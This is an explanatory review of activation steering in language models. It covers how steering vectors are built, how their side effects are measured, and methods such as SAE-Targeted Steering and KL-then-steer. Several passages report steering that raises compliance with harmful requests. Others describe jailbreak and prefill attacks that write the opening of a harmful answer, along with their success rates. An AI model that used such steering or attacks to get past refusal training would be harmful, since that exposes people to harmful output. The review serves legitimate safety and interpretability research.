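# Steering language models without damaging unrelated behavior

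## How steering works and how its damage is measured

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its trained weights. Researchers have used it to make chat models refuse more or fewer requests, flatter their users less and hallucinate less. It also takes little compute. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), preparing to steer a model took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. However, steering usually changes other behaviors besides the one it targets.

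### From the residual stream to the steering vector

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from the ones before it. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers, 28 or 32 of them in the mid-sized models common in this research. For each token the model carries a running vector of several thousand numbers from the first layer to the last. The name for it is the residual stream, and the standard account comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream starts as a vector that stands for the token alone. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write one layer as two additions:

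h_mid = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h_next = h_mid + Feedforward(Norm(h_mid))

Norm first rescales the vector to a standard size. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feedforward part works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector once more and turns it into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

A steering vector is a fixed direction that someone adds to this stream. The usual recipe is the difference in means. Panickssery and colleagues took multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behavior, such as sycophancy, and the other shows its opposite. They ran each question twice, ending once with the letter of each answer, and recorded the residual stream at that letter. Then they subtracted and averaged over all N questions:

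v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

The two prompts in a pair differ by a single token, so subtracting their activations cancels most of the question's content. The remaining difference reflects the behavior, plus anything else that differed consistently between the two sets of answers.

Steering replaces h with h + kv, where k is the steering strength. A negative k pushes the model away from the behavior. Papers differ in where they add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues add it at one layer, to every token after the user's prompt. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, add a vector at each of layers 2 to 22, to every token, including those in the prompt. Strengths therefore can't be compared directly across papers. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, offers a partial remedy, which is to report the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical length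 of the residual stream at that layer. This makes the size of the added vector comparable across papers, but not its effect on the model.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so the term kv remains in it all the way to the output. Each later layer also reads an altered input, which changes what it adds. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the final vector, before the last rescaling, as h + kv + R(k), where h is the residual stream at the steered layer before the edit and R(k) is everything the later layers add after reading the altered stream. The edit also affects later tokens, because attention lets each new token read from a cache of earlier ones. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that small edits compound across layers and tokens until the model is oversteered. The one direct measurement here is evidence against this. *VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model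 only at paragraph breaks, then replayed identical answers with and without the edit. The token right after a steered break changed strongly, but the rest changed very little. However, only 3–5% of tokens were steered, so the result doesn't show what happens when every token is.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, for small steering strengths k, the average prediction loss grows with k² in a simplified model that has fitted its training data perfectly. There is no linear term, so neither a positive nor a negative k can reduce the loss. They found the same U-shaped curve in real models, on a million tokens of web text. When k is very large, the rescaling step leaves only the steering vector, and the output stops depending on the prompt. With a vector for joy at strength 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

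At least at strengths near zero, then, steering can only raise loss on broad text, but it can improve a single test score. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that some weak interventions improved scores unrelated to the target, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain.

### What counts as a side effect, and how to measure one

The target effect is the change in behavior that steering is meant to produce. A side effect is any other change, welcome or not. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward about 50 behaviors, one at a time, and had a judge model score every output on 67 behaviors. Between 33% and 50% of behavior pairs showed a significant link, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behavior. The median side effect moved the score by 0.20–0.25 on a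 four-point scale, while random vectors moved it by about 0.007. Much of the change was along a single axis, from elaborate answers to terse ones.

Few studies measure as many as 67 behaviors. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, sort the possible checks into three kinds. General checks cover fluency and unrelated abilities. Control checks cover behaviors close to the target, such as refusing harmful requests when the aim is to reduce needless refusals. Robustness checks test whether those nearby behaviors persist under attack. Of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks in their survey, eight had general checks, two had control checks and none tested robustness. Most of the evidence on damage therefore comes from a few general measures, each of which misses some kinds of damage.

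Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and detects small changes in the model's predictions. But it is usually measured on text the model didn't write, so it doesn't directly show how well the steered model writes. Measuring it on the model's own output can also mislead, because repetitive text is easy to predict and can score well.

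To measure judged coherence, a second language model grades the output. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade fluency as 0, 1 or 2, where 2 allows minor issues, so a slightly damaged output can still get a 2. The judge can also be inaccurate. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared an automatic judge of factual correction with their raters. The judge reached a macro-F1 of 0.562, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and they drew no firm conclusions from its results.

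MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Panickssery and colleagues drew ten questions from each subject, cut the options to two, and found no significant effect of steering. They also found that larger steering strengths visibly degraded free text, so they capped the strength. Picking a letter takes only one token, so a model can do it even when steering has left it unable to write a page of text. In Raj's experiments, at strengths chosen to limit losses on multiple-choice benchmarks, 12 of 288 sets of free-form answers included one that had not ended after 4,096 tokens.

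GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems that the model works through in writing, so an early mistake carries into the final answer. Raj chose steering strengths that kept scores on MMLU and two similar tests within a limit of three percentage points, then ran GSM8K, which had not been used to choose them. Scores on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.24 points. This figure is uncertain because Raj used the same 64 questions throughout, so each question is worth 1.6 points, and only 14 of 56 conditions showed a drop larger than the statistical noise. Still, it is a reason to distrust any claim of preserved ability based only on multiple-choice tests.

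MT-Bench comes closest to ordinary use. It has 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up turn, and GPT-4 grades the answers. Its single score doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure, such as refusing harmless requests and producing garbled text. When Stickland and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b-chat a system prompt urging caution, its score fell from 6.53 to 3.54 because the model refused harmless requests.

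The last measure needs no questions with right answers. KL divergence compares the next-token probabilities p of the original model with those of the steered model, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

KL divergence is zero when p and q give every token t the same probability. Researchers average it over neutral prompts, which are ordinary inputs unrelated to the target behavior. Luo and colleagues do so over a horizon of 16 tokens. KL detects changes too small to flip any test answer, but it doesn't measure what those changes mean. Suppose the original model gives one token 90% and another 10%, and steering makes that 80% and 20%. The divergence is about 0.037 whether the two tokens are "big" and "large" or the right and wrong digit of a sum. KL values from different papers are not comparable because they depend on the prompts, the horizon, and the order of p and q, which Stickland and colleagues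 reverse.

### One problem, many meanings of "little else"

Put abstractly, the methods all address the same problem:

minimize D(steered model, original model), subject to target effect ≥ τ

Here D is some measure of unwanted change and τ is the desired effect. One can also fix the amount of damage and maximize the effect. The methods differ in how they define D and where they impose the limit.

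Raj defines D as the worst drop on any of three benchmarks, leaving only steering strength to adjust. Stickland and colleagues define D as KL divergence, measured mostly on benign requests, and train the model's weights ahead of steering to keep it low. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define D as the squared change in the activation, with more weight on directions the model uses heavily. They compute the edit that minimizes D separately for each activation, without looking at outputs.

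They also fix the cosine between the steered activation and the target direction, instead of fixing the target effect as the general problem does. One can compute a cosine without generating any text, but two edits with the same cosine may change behavior by different amounts, so any comparison between methods must measure behavior.

### Why strengths must match

A steering method may do little damage only because it has little effect on the target behavior. Nguyen and colleagues report an example on Gemma-2-9B-IT, where the target behavior was compliance with harmful requests. Plain vector addition reached a success rate of 30–40% but reduced task performance by 10–20%. Angular Steering kept performance intact, but its success rate stayed under 10%. These figures do not show that Angular Steering would do less damage at the same success rate, since it barely steered the model.

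Luo and colleagues calculate that, for small steps, the target effect grows in proportion to the steering strength k, while KL divergence on neutral prompts grows with k². Halving the strength therefore keeps half the effect but causes only a quarter of the damage. The ratio of effect to damage doubles as a result, whatever the method, so it isn't a fair way to compare methods at different strengths.

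In an invented example, methods A and B are both meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, and each has a recommended strength.

| Setting | Gain in refusals (points) | KL on neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A, recommended strength | 20 | 0.02 |
| B, recommended strength | 40 | 0.06 |
| A at double strength, if the small-step rule holds | 40 | 0.08 |
| A at double strength, if damage grows more slowly | 40 | 0.05 |

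Deciding whether A or B is safer requires measuring A's damage at the higher strength, where it steers as hard as B. The first two rows, where A looks three times safer, don't include that measurement. At the higher strength, A will do more damage than B if the small-step rule holds, but could do less if its damage grows more slowly than the rule predicts. This matched-strength comparison sets both methods to the same target effect and compares their side effects. One can also match the side effect and compare the target effects, as Luo and colleagues do by holding KL between 0.09 and 0.11.

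Using the same k for both methods does not ensure that steering has the same effect. Stickland and colleagues tested steering on Llama-2-7b-chat and on a copy trained to tolerate it, including against an attack that writes the opening of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. At k = −0.5, the trained copy had the better MT-Bench score, 6.43 against 6.05, but the attack also succeeded slightly more often against it, 88% against 86%. At k = −0.75, the attack succeeded 74% of the time against both, and the trained copy scored 5.17 on MT-Bench against 4.67 for the original. Only the second comparison supports the training method, because the attack success rates match. This match is approximate, since the attack used 50 requests and a single request changes the rate by two percentage points.

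A full curve of side effects against target effect is better than a single matched pair. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, includes such a curve among its requirements for evaluating steering, along with tests of behaviors that should not change. Many studies lack the curve. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) tested only one strength and acknowledges that it cannot tell whether a lower one would have preserved accuracy. Yang and colleagues plotted curves for 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, and found that no activation-steering method achieved a larger target effect than a well-written prompt without a larger combined side effect. The combined score weights eleven measures equally, and the ranking of methods differs between measures.

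Steering strength also needs to be tested on different questions from those used to choose it. When Raj did this, the average gain in target behavior was almost the same on the new questions (0.124, compared with 0.125), but only 9 of 24 settings kept the damage within the limit of one percentage point. This was partly because Raj's statistical criterion was demanding, but a paper that tunes and reports on the same questions will tend to understate the damage.

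### Where the damage might come from

Researchers disagree about why steering damages unrelated behavior, and they have proposed a different remedy for each suspected cause. The vector may carry other concepts along with the intended one, in which case the remedy is to build a cleaner vector, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a few nameable features. Another explanation is that the difference-in-means recipe doesn't constrain the model's outputs, so some researchers add a penalty on changes to neutral prompts. A third is that the vector overlaps with the directions that ordinary tasks use. Researchers who hold this view either turn the edit away from those directions or confine it to the null space, where ordinary activations have no component. The vector may also be fine but applied to too many tokens, in which case steering fewer of them should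 be enough. Finally, some researchers attribute the damage to adding a vector that the model wasn't trained with, so they apply it during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. More than one of these explanations could hold for the same model.

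## Choosing vectors by the features they change in the model's output

If a difference-in-means vector for politeness comes from polite examples that are also longer and more formal than the rude ones, it will push the model toward length and formality as well as politeness. The vector can be written as v = a + c, where a produces the target effect and c is everything else. Steering at strength k adds ka + kc. Raising k until the model behaves as intended therefore also adds more of c, and no choice of k removes c while keeping a. A vector with less c should reach the same target effect with fewer side effects.

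*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that real vectors are mixed in this way. The researchers made a vector by subtracting safe answers from unsafe ones. It contained components related to refusing requests, and removing only those components changed the model's behavior in a targeted way. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a vector for happiness made a model comply with harmful requests. A mixed vector would explain that result, as well as the 22 to 33 side effects that Ong and colleagues found for each behavior they steered. But even a completely clean vector could have such effects if the model itself links happiness to compliance. Telling these explanations apart requires cleaning the vector and checking whether the side effects shrink.

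### What a sparse autoencoder finds

Cleaning a vector requires some way of seeing what is in it. The individual numbers in the residual stream don't help much, because each one takes part in many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition: the model stores more concepts than the stream has numbers, as overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to pull these directions apart. It learns from a large collection of activations at one layer, and has two parts:

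f(x) = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = f(x)W_dec + b_dec

The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature activations, f(x). The function σ sets weak and negative values to zero, so only a few features are active on any token. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, one for each active feature. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active features. A person or, more often, another language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a label for what it stands for.

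The most obvious use of SAE features is to supply the steering vector, though researchers also use them to decide which directions an edit should avoid. To steer with a feature, researchers choose one whose label matches the concept they want and add its decoder direction to the residual stream. If the label describes what the direction does, this vector should contain only that concept.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested this idea on Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics. MMLU scores stayed close to normal for all 29 features at steering factors between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range. Even within the range, features had effects that their labels didn't suggest. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views shifted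 answers about immigration by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration shifted them by only 3.9%. Two features, for neutrality and for multiple perspectives, reduced bias in all nine categories tested. In a few preliminary experiments, prompting had off-target effects comparable to those of feature steering. This suggests that some of these effects come from links between concepts in the model, which a cleaner vector would not remove.

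A feature's label can mislead someone choosing a steering vector, because it describes the text that activates the feature rather than what the model writes after that text. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma-2-2B that is active on the name of a month when it follows a day, as in "1st of January". Adding this feature's direction makes the model write the digits of years, which usually come next in a date, rather than write about months. Similarly, steering with a feature that is active on the word "say" increased the activation of a feature for "hello".

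### SAE-Targeted Steering

Chalnev and colleagues therefore stopped using the SAE as a source of steering vectors and used it as a measuring instrument. Their method, SAE-Targeted Steering, starts by adding a vector at layer 12 and letting the model write. They feed the finished text back through the model up to layer 12, encode the activations with an SAE of 16,384 features, and average each feature over all the text. Doing the same for text from the unsteered model and subtracting gives the effect of the vector:

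y = average f(x) on steered text − average f(x) on unsteered text

The first measurements used 896 completions for each vector, each 32 tokens long. Steering with the vector for the month feature increased the activation of features for the number two, the space before a number and the last digit of a year. The largest increase was in a feature that has no clear meaning and is active on 45% of tokens.

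They then collected y for 50,000 vectors, which they took from the decoder of a larger SAE at the same layer. From these pairs they fitted a linear map that predicts the effect of any vector x:

ŷ = xM + b

Column j of M, written M_j, shows how each coordinate of the steering vector changes feature j. The vector b holds the changes that appear whatever direction one adds. To steer toward feature j, they compute

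s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

and rescale s to length 1. The first term is the unit vector with the largest predicted effect on feature j. The second term subtracts the direction that would most reinforce the general changes in b.

In an invented example, the residual stream has two numbers and there are two features, one for weddings and one for repetitive text. The values are M₁ = (5, 0), M₂ = (0.7, 2.4) and b = (0, 2), so steering in any direction adds 2 to repetition. The first term is (5, 0)/5 = (1, 0). For the second term, Mb = 0·M₁ + 2·M₂ = (1.4, 4.8), which has length 5, so the unit vector is (0.28, 0.96). Subtracting this from the first term gives (0.72, −0.96), and rescaling to length 1 gives s = (0.6, −0.8).

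| Steering vector | Predicted change in weddings | Predicted change in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| First term only, (1, 0) | 5 | 0.7 + 2 = 2.7 |
| Full formula, (0.6, −0.8) | 3 | 0.42 − 1.92 + 2 = 0.5 |

The correction gives up two fifths of the wedding effect and removes about four fifths of the repetition.

The formula does not constrain the other 16,383 features. Chalnev and colleagues explain that the way they set the strength while collecting data protects those features. For each of the 50,000 vectors, they chose the strength that raised the model's prediction loss by 0.5, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.65. A vector that disturbs many things reaches this limit at a low strength, so its measured effect on any single feature is small. When fitting the map, they recorded every vector at length 1, regardless of its strength. M_j therefore favors directions that change feature j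 a lot for a fixed increase in loss.

A more obvious way to use the map is to solve for a vector that raises feature j and leaves all other features unchanged. The pseudoinverse of M gives the closest available solution. Chalnev and colleagues tried this, and it scored an average of 0.120 on the test described next, compared with 0.360 for their own formula. On one topic, Christianity, it scored almost zero. They don't explain the failure. One plausible reason is that a pseudoinverse relies on small differences between the columns of M, which measurement noise distorts most. The result counts against the idea that one can simply read the side effects off an SAE and cancel them.

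### How well it worked

The test used the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which isn't trained as a chat assistant, and nine topics or attitudes such as weddings, London, anger and conspiracy theories. For each method and strength, the model wrote 256 completions of 32 tokens, starting from "I think". GPT-4o-mini graded each set for the target behavior and for coherence, and Chalnev and colleagues scaled the two grades to between 0 and 1 and multiplied them. At the best strength for each method and topic, SAE-Targeted Steering averaged 0.360, against 0.217 for difference-in-means vectors and 0.129 for adding the feature's own direction. It scored clearly highest on seven of the nine topics.

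Part of SAE-Targeted Steering's lead comes from steering toward London, where it scored 0.538. The other two methods produced almost no mentions of the city and scored below 0.05. Without London, the lead over difference-in-means falls from 0.14 to 0.10. SAE-Targeted Steering also failed on London when the strength was too high. Above 160, well past the best setting, the model wrote almost entirely about fashion shows and art exhibitions in the city.

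On the larger Gemma-2-9B, the average was still higher, 0.338 against 0.253, but difference-in-means scored higher on four topics and tied on one. The SAE for that model had no feature for London alone, so Chalnev and colleagues combined its features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. The approach can only target concepts that the SAE has learned.

The coherence grades may also be unreliable. SAE-Targeted Steering at first raised coherence from the unsteered model's 0.64 to about 0.71. Chalnev and colleagues traced the rise to the second term of the formula. Steering with that term alone raised coherence to 0.72 but also filled the text with proper nouns, and they suspect that the judge may give higher grades to such text.

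More importantly, the test has no neutral prompts and no capability benchmark. Every completion starts from the same two words, and incoherence is the only side effect that can lower the score. If a model also brought up weddings while solving an arithmetic problem, its score would not change.

Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) supplied the missing benchmarks in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*. Their method extends SAE-Targeted Steering from one feature to several. They encode desired and undesired examples with the SAE and subtract the undesired average from the desired one. They drop features that are active on more than 1% of tokens or that respond mainly to the start-of-text marker, then keep the few with the largest positive difference. They convert these features into a steering vector with the linear map that Chalnev and colleagues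 fitted. The average scores from both sets of experiments are below.

| Method | 2B, Chalnev and colleagues | 2B, Soo and colleagues | 9B, Chalnev and colleagues | 9B, Soo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature's own direction | 0.129 | 0.140 | 0.218 | 0.227 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.217 | 0.220 | 0.253 | 0.273 |
| SAE-Targeted Steering | 0.360 | 0.365 | 0.338 | 0.347 |
| Feature Guided Activation Additions | – | 0.470 | – | 0.398 |

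The new method beat all the others on eight of nine topics with the 2B model, but on only four with the 9B model. Soo and colleagues also gave it an advantage in tuning by choosing the number of features separately for each topic.

They then measured perplexity on web text and accuracy on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, with vectors from all four methods in the 2B model. All four left the benchmark scores close to normal below a strength of about 50 and caused a steep decline between 50 and 150. The curves were similar, except that adding a feature's own direction began to raise perplexity at a lower strength. This decline matters because the best strengths on the topic test are often above 50. In the 2B model, the best strength was 80 for love with the method of Soo and colleagues, and 100 for London with SAE-Targeted Steering. The benchmark runs used other topics (anger, Christianity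 and conspiracy theories), so they don't give the exact loss at those settings, but they make some loss likely.

These curves, though, compare the methods at equal steering strength rather than equal target effect. SAE-Targeted Steering may well do less damage at the same target effect, but this is a guess because neither study plots benchmark losses against target effect.

### Predicting which features will steer well

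Building the linear map takes a lot of computation. If each of the 50,000 vectors needs 896 completions of 32 tokens, the model has to generate about 1.4 billion tokens, and this must be repeated for every new layer. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposes a check that needs only one pass through the model per feature. The method uses the feature's own direction as the steering vector and discards features that have little effect on the output.

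First they multiply the feature's direction into the model's vocabulary scores and note the 20 tokens it favors most. Then they amplify the feature strongly while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They take whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest, and combine its probability p with its rank r in a vocabulary of size |V|:

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without amplification. A high score means amplifying the feature makes the model produce the tokens its direction points to.

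One feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B is active on the word "primary" and its direction promotes that word, but its output score is only 0.000005. Steering with it at moderate strength had no recognizable effect, and at high strength the model kept repeating "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature for hair at layer 22 has an output score of 0.81, and when steered with it at the right strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. Across the two Gemma-2 models, high output scores were rare in the first half of the layers and common in the last third.

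Arad and colleagues tested the filter on AxBench, a benchmark on which Wu and colleagues had found that SAE steering did worse than simple baselines. AxBench combines grades for concept, fluency and following the instruction into a score from 0 to 2. At layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546. At layer 31, the average rose from 0.387 to 0.470. The reported two- to threefold improvement is relative to the lower scores that Wu and colleagues had published, 0.191 and 0.140. Some of the gain may come from dropping hard concepts, because the filter removes every concept whose feature fails it, whereas the published baselines cover all the concepts. Prompting scored 1.07 at both layers.

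Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, combined the output score with better labels. They matched features to users' tags on posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and chose the strength separately for each feature. SAE steering then performed almost as well on AxBench as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but prompting still did better. Choosing good features seems to matter more than choosing many. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) ranked features by several existing methods and found that adding more top-ranked features did not keep improving the result for any of them.

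AxBench rewards fluent answers that include the concept, so these results are weak evidence about unrelated behavior. Duan (2026) measured side effects directly in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*. He steered each of four models with 300 features, one at a time, and counted how many features at a later layer changed by more than a small threshold. He then tried to predict this count from statistics available before steering, such as how closely the directions of other features surround a feature's direction.

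On Llama-3.1-8B, the features Duan predicted to be clean disturbed 0.209 later features per unit of effect on the output, about a quarter less than the 0.281 for those predicted to be messy. The two groups had almost exactly the same total effect on the output, so this is close to a matched-strength comparison. On Gemma-2-2B the difference was much smaller, 0.433 against 0.450. The most useful statistic also differed between models, so anyone using this method would have to refit the predictor for each one. Each group had only 25 features, and disturbing later features may not change what the model writes.

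### Cleaning an existing vector

In *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the contamination view more directly by removing the unwanted concepts from a difference-in-means vector. They built vectors for five behaviors, including sycophancy and hallucination, from only 50 pairs of examples each, and used an SAE to list the features that were more active on the positive examples. They then used GPT-4o-mini to classify each feature, based on its label, as relevant or irrelevant to the behavior. On average, 104 features were classified as irrelevant and 7.6 as relevant. When the behavior was preferring short-term rewards, the irrelevant features included ones for government authority and numerical data.

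Their method subtracts a weighted average of the irrelevant directions from the vector. It then adds relevant features that the 50 examples had missed, which it finds by comparing labels:

v′ = α₁v − α₂v_noise + α₃v_useful

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the original vectors produced the target behavior in 45.6% of answers and the refined ones in 56.4%. Subtracting the noise alone gave 49.2%, and adding the missing features alone gave 52.8%. With 50 test questions for each behavior, the gain from subtraction alone was nine answers out of 250. Success was highest with about 15 to 20 relevant features and declined with more, much as *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* found.

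Subtraction removed over 90% of the listed features but slightly lowered entropy, from 7.13 to 7.02. Entropy was the only measure of text quality, and it falls when text becomes repetitive. If contamination were the main source of damage, the text should have become noticeably better. Wang and colleagues ran no capability benchmark. Their result supports the claim that vectors from small datasets are noisy and incomplete, but it gives no evidence that the noise causes the side effects. *YaPO* (2026), which describes steering vectors learned directly in an SAE's feature space, doesn't settle the question either. It reports MMLU scores close to the unsteered model's for every method compared, including those that don't use an SAE.

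A more basic objection is that SAEs may misrepresent what a steering vector contains. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) separately fed a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and a vector of zeros, which contains nothing, into an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Four of the five most active features were the same for both. The top feature had an activation of 95.0 for the corrigibility vector and 89.1 for the zeros.

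The problem comes from the encoder's bias, b_enc. Ordinary activations share some components whatever the text, and the SAE learns a bias that offsets them. For the top feature, this bias is 86.2. Subtracting one set of activations from another cancels the shared components, but the encoder still adds the bias. Making the steering vector longer doesn't help, because it doesn't restore the shared components.

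An SAE also can't assign negative values to features, so it gives a value of zero to features that a steering vector suppresses. Such features may be common. Mayne and colleagues found that 51.2% of the features active on their examples were more active on the negative examples than on the positive ones. Worse, suppressing one feature can look like activating another that points in the opposite direction. In their example, the SAE gave a positive value to a feature that was rarely active on either set of examples, because its direction was nearly opposite to that of a feature the vector suppressed.

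This objection mostly doesn't apply to SAE-Targeted Steering, because it encodes only activations from finished text, never a steering vector, and the effects it measures can be negative. Wang and colleagues and Soo and colleagues avoid the problem with the bias by encoding the positive and negative examples separately and then subtracting, as Mayne and colleagues suggest. But neither method makes much use of the features that are more active on the negative examples, which the vector suppresses. Wang and colleagues look for noise only among features that are more active on the positive examples, so any noise among the suppressed features stays in the vector. Soo and colleagues tried including suppressed features but dropped them because steering got worse. They suggest that examples of a concept resemble each other, while examples of its absence can be about anything, so suppressing the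 features that the negative examples share removes language that the model needs.

Hiramatsu and colleagues respond by training a new SAE on differences between activations instead of the activations themselves. They pair each token's activation from the positive examples with the most similar one from the negative examples and subtract. The new SAE has a small dictionary and no decoder bias, so it reconstructs each difference purely as a sum of learned directions. Its coefficients still can't be negative, but it can learn "less of this concept" as a separate direction. To label a direction, they steer with it and have a judge model compare the answers with unsteered ones, which also avoids relying on the texts that activate the direction. Their experiments with removing components show that the directions affect behavior, but don't establish how much general ability the cleaned vectors preserve.

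### Changing the layer instead of the vector

If concepts overlap inside the model, even a well-chosen vector may disturb other behaviors. In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore change the part of the model that receives the vector. They replace the feedforward part of one layer with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that computes the layer's output through a large set of sparse features. While training the transcoder, they steer it toward a target behavior and penalize changes in the model's answers to harmful requests. They then freeze the transcoder and fit ordinary steering vectors in its feature space.

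Yu and colleagues again steered toward corrigibility, and measured the side effect as compliance with harmful requests from three datasets kept out of training. On Gemma-3-4B, steering the original model with an optimized vector brought the target score to 79.7% and raised harmful compliance from 11.4% to 42.5%. With the replacement layer, the target score was 79.6% and harmful compliance only 14.4%. Because the target scores are almost equal, this is stronger evidence than most of the results above. However, the replacement layer had already raised the target score from 77.1% to 78.5% before any steering, so steering added only 1.1 points with the new layer, compared with 2.6 in the original model. That difference is too small to account for a 28-point reduction in harmful compliance, but the cause of the reduction is still unclear, because they both added sparse features and trained the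 layer with a penalty on changed outputs. The penalty may have caused most of the reduction.

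## Penalizing changes in the model's output on neutral prompts

Researchers can choose an edit that keeps the KL divergence between the original and edited models' outputs small on neutral prompts. Unlike cleaning a vector, this doesn't require them to know which parts of the vector are unwanted, which SAE labels don't reliably show. The damage may come from a contaminated vector, from concepts that the model itself links, or from something nobody has identified, but it reaches the user only through the output, so constraining the output should limit it.

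Limiting the length of the added vector would be simpler, but length is a poor guide to harm. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, study vectors added just before the model turns its final activation into token scores. For small edits they show that

KL ≈ ½ × variance of the changes in token scores

where each token counts in proportion to its original probability. An edit that raises every score by the same amount costs nothing, because the probabilities stay the same. Slightly raising the score of one token costs about 25 times as much if the token had a probability of 50% as it does if the probability was 1%. Two vectors of equal length can therefore differ greatly in how much they disturb the output.

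Researchers use KL in three ways. Some use it to train the model's weights so that steering does less damage to unrelated behavior. Others leave the weights alone and use KL to choose the vector, or a set of multipliers used in its place. The simplest method keeps both the weights and the vector fixed and uses KL only to cap the steering strength. A cap can prevent severe damage, but it can't improve the trade-off between effect and damage, because it only picks a point on the vector's existing trade-off curve.

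### Training the model to tolerate steering

Stickland and colleagues suggest that steering does damage because the model never met steered activations during training. Their method, KL-then-steer, exposes the model to steering vectors in advance and trains it to answer ordinary requests as if nobody had added anything. The loss is

L = average over v and x of KL(trained model with v added ‖ original model without v)

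Here x is text from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chat conversations, and v is a randomly chosen steering vector. Each training step goes as follows:

1. With a probability of 12.5%, leave the model unsteered for this step. Otherwise pick a concept at random, such as crime or anger.
2. Take 5 to 10 pairs of sentences, each with one about the concept and one about something harmless, such as tennis, and compute the difference-in-means vector.
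3. Multiply the vector by a random strength between −c and c, and add it to the model's activations.
4. Compare the model's next-token probabilities with the original's on a batch of 16 examples, and adjust the weights to bring them closer.

Training ran for 13,000 steps, which took about 12 hours on one GPU. The unsteered steps help preserve the model's normal behavior when no steering is applied. Without steering, the model trained with these steps scored 6.63 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.44 when every training step used a vector and 6.53 for the original model.

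Stickland and colleagues found that steering still worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, even after the model had been trained to ignore steering vectors. They acknowledge the concern that this training could make steering useless. They think it didn't because the UltraChat requests used in training look nothing like jailbreaks, so the model learns to ignore vectors only on ordinary requests.

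The tests used Llama-2-7b-chat with a vector for refusing harmful requests. One benchmark used ten handwritten jailbreak formats, and the other used the prefill attack, which begins the model's reply with the start of a harmful answer. The preference-trained model in the table was trained on pairs of better and worse answers by adjusting a small set of added weights (LoRA).

| Model | Strength k | Jailbreak success (%) | Prefill success (%) | MT-Bench |
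|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3 | 92 | 6.53 |
| Original | −0.75 | 17.6 | 74 | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | −0.5 | 17.7 | 88 | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer | −0.75 | 17.6 | 74 | 5.17 |
| Preference-trained | 0 | 14.3 | 78 | 6.43 |
| Preference-trained | −0.125 | 13.4 | 80 | 6.17 |
| KL-then-steer + preference-trained | −0.125 | 13.5 | 76 | 6.30 |
| Original with cautious system prompt | 0 | 15.2 | 88 | 4.44 |

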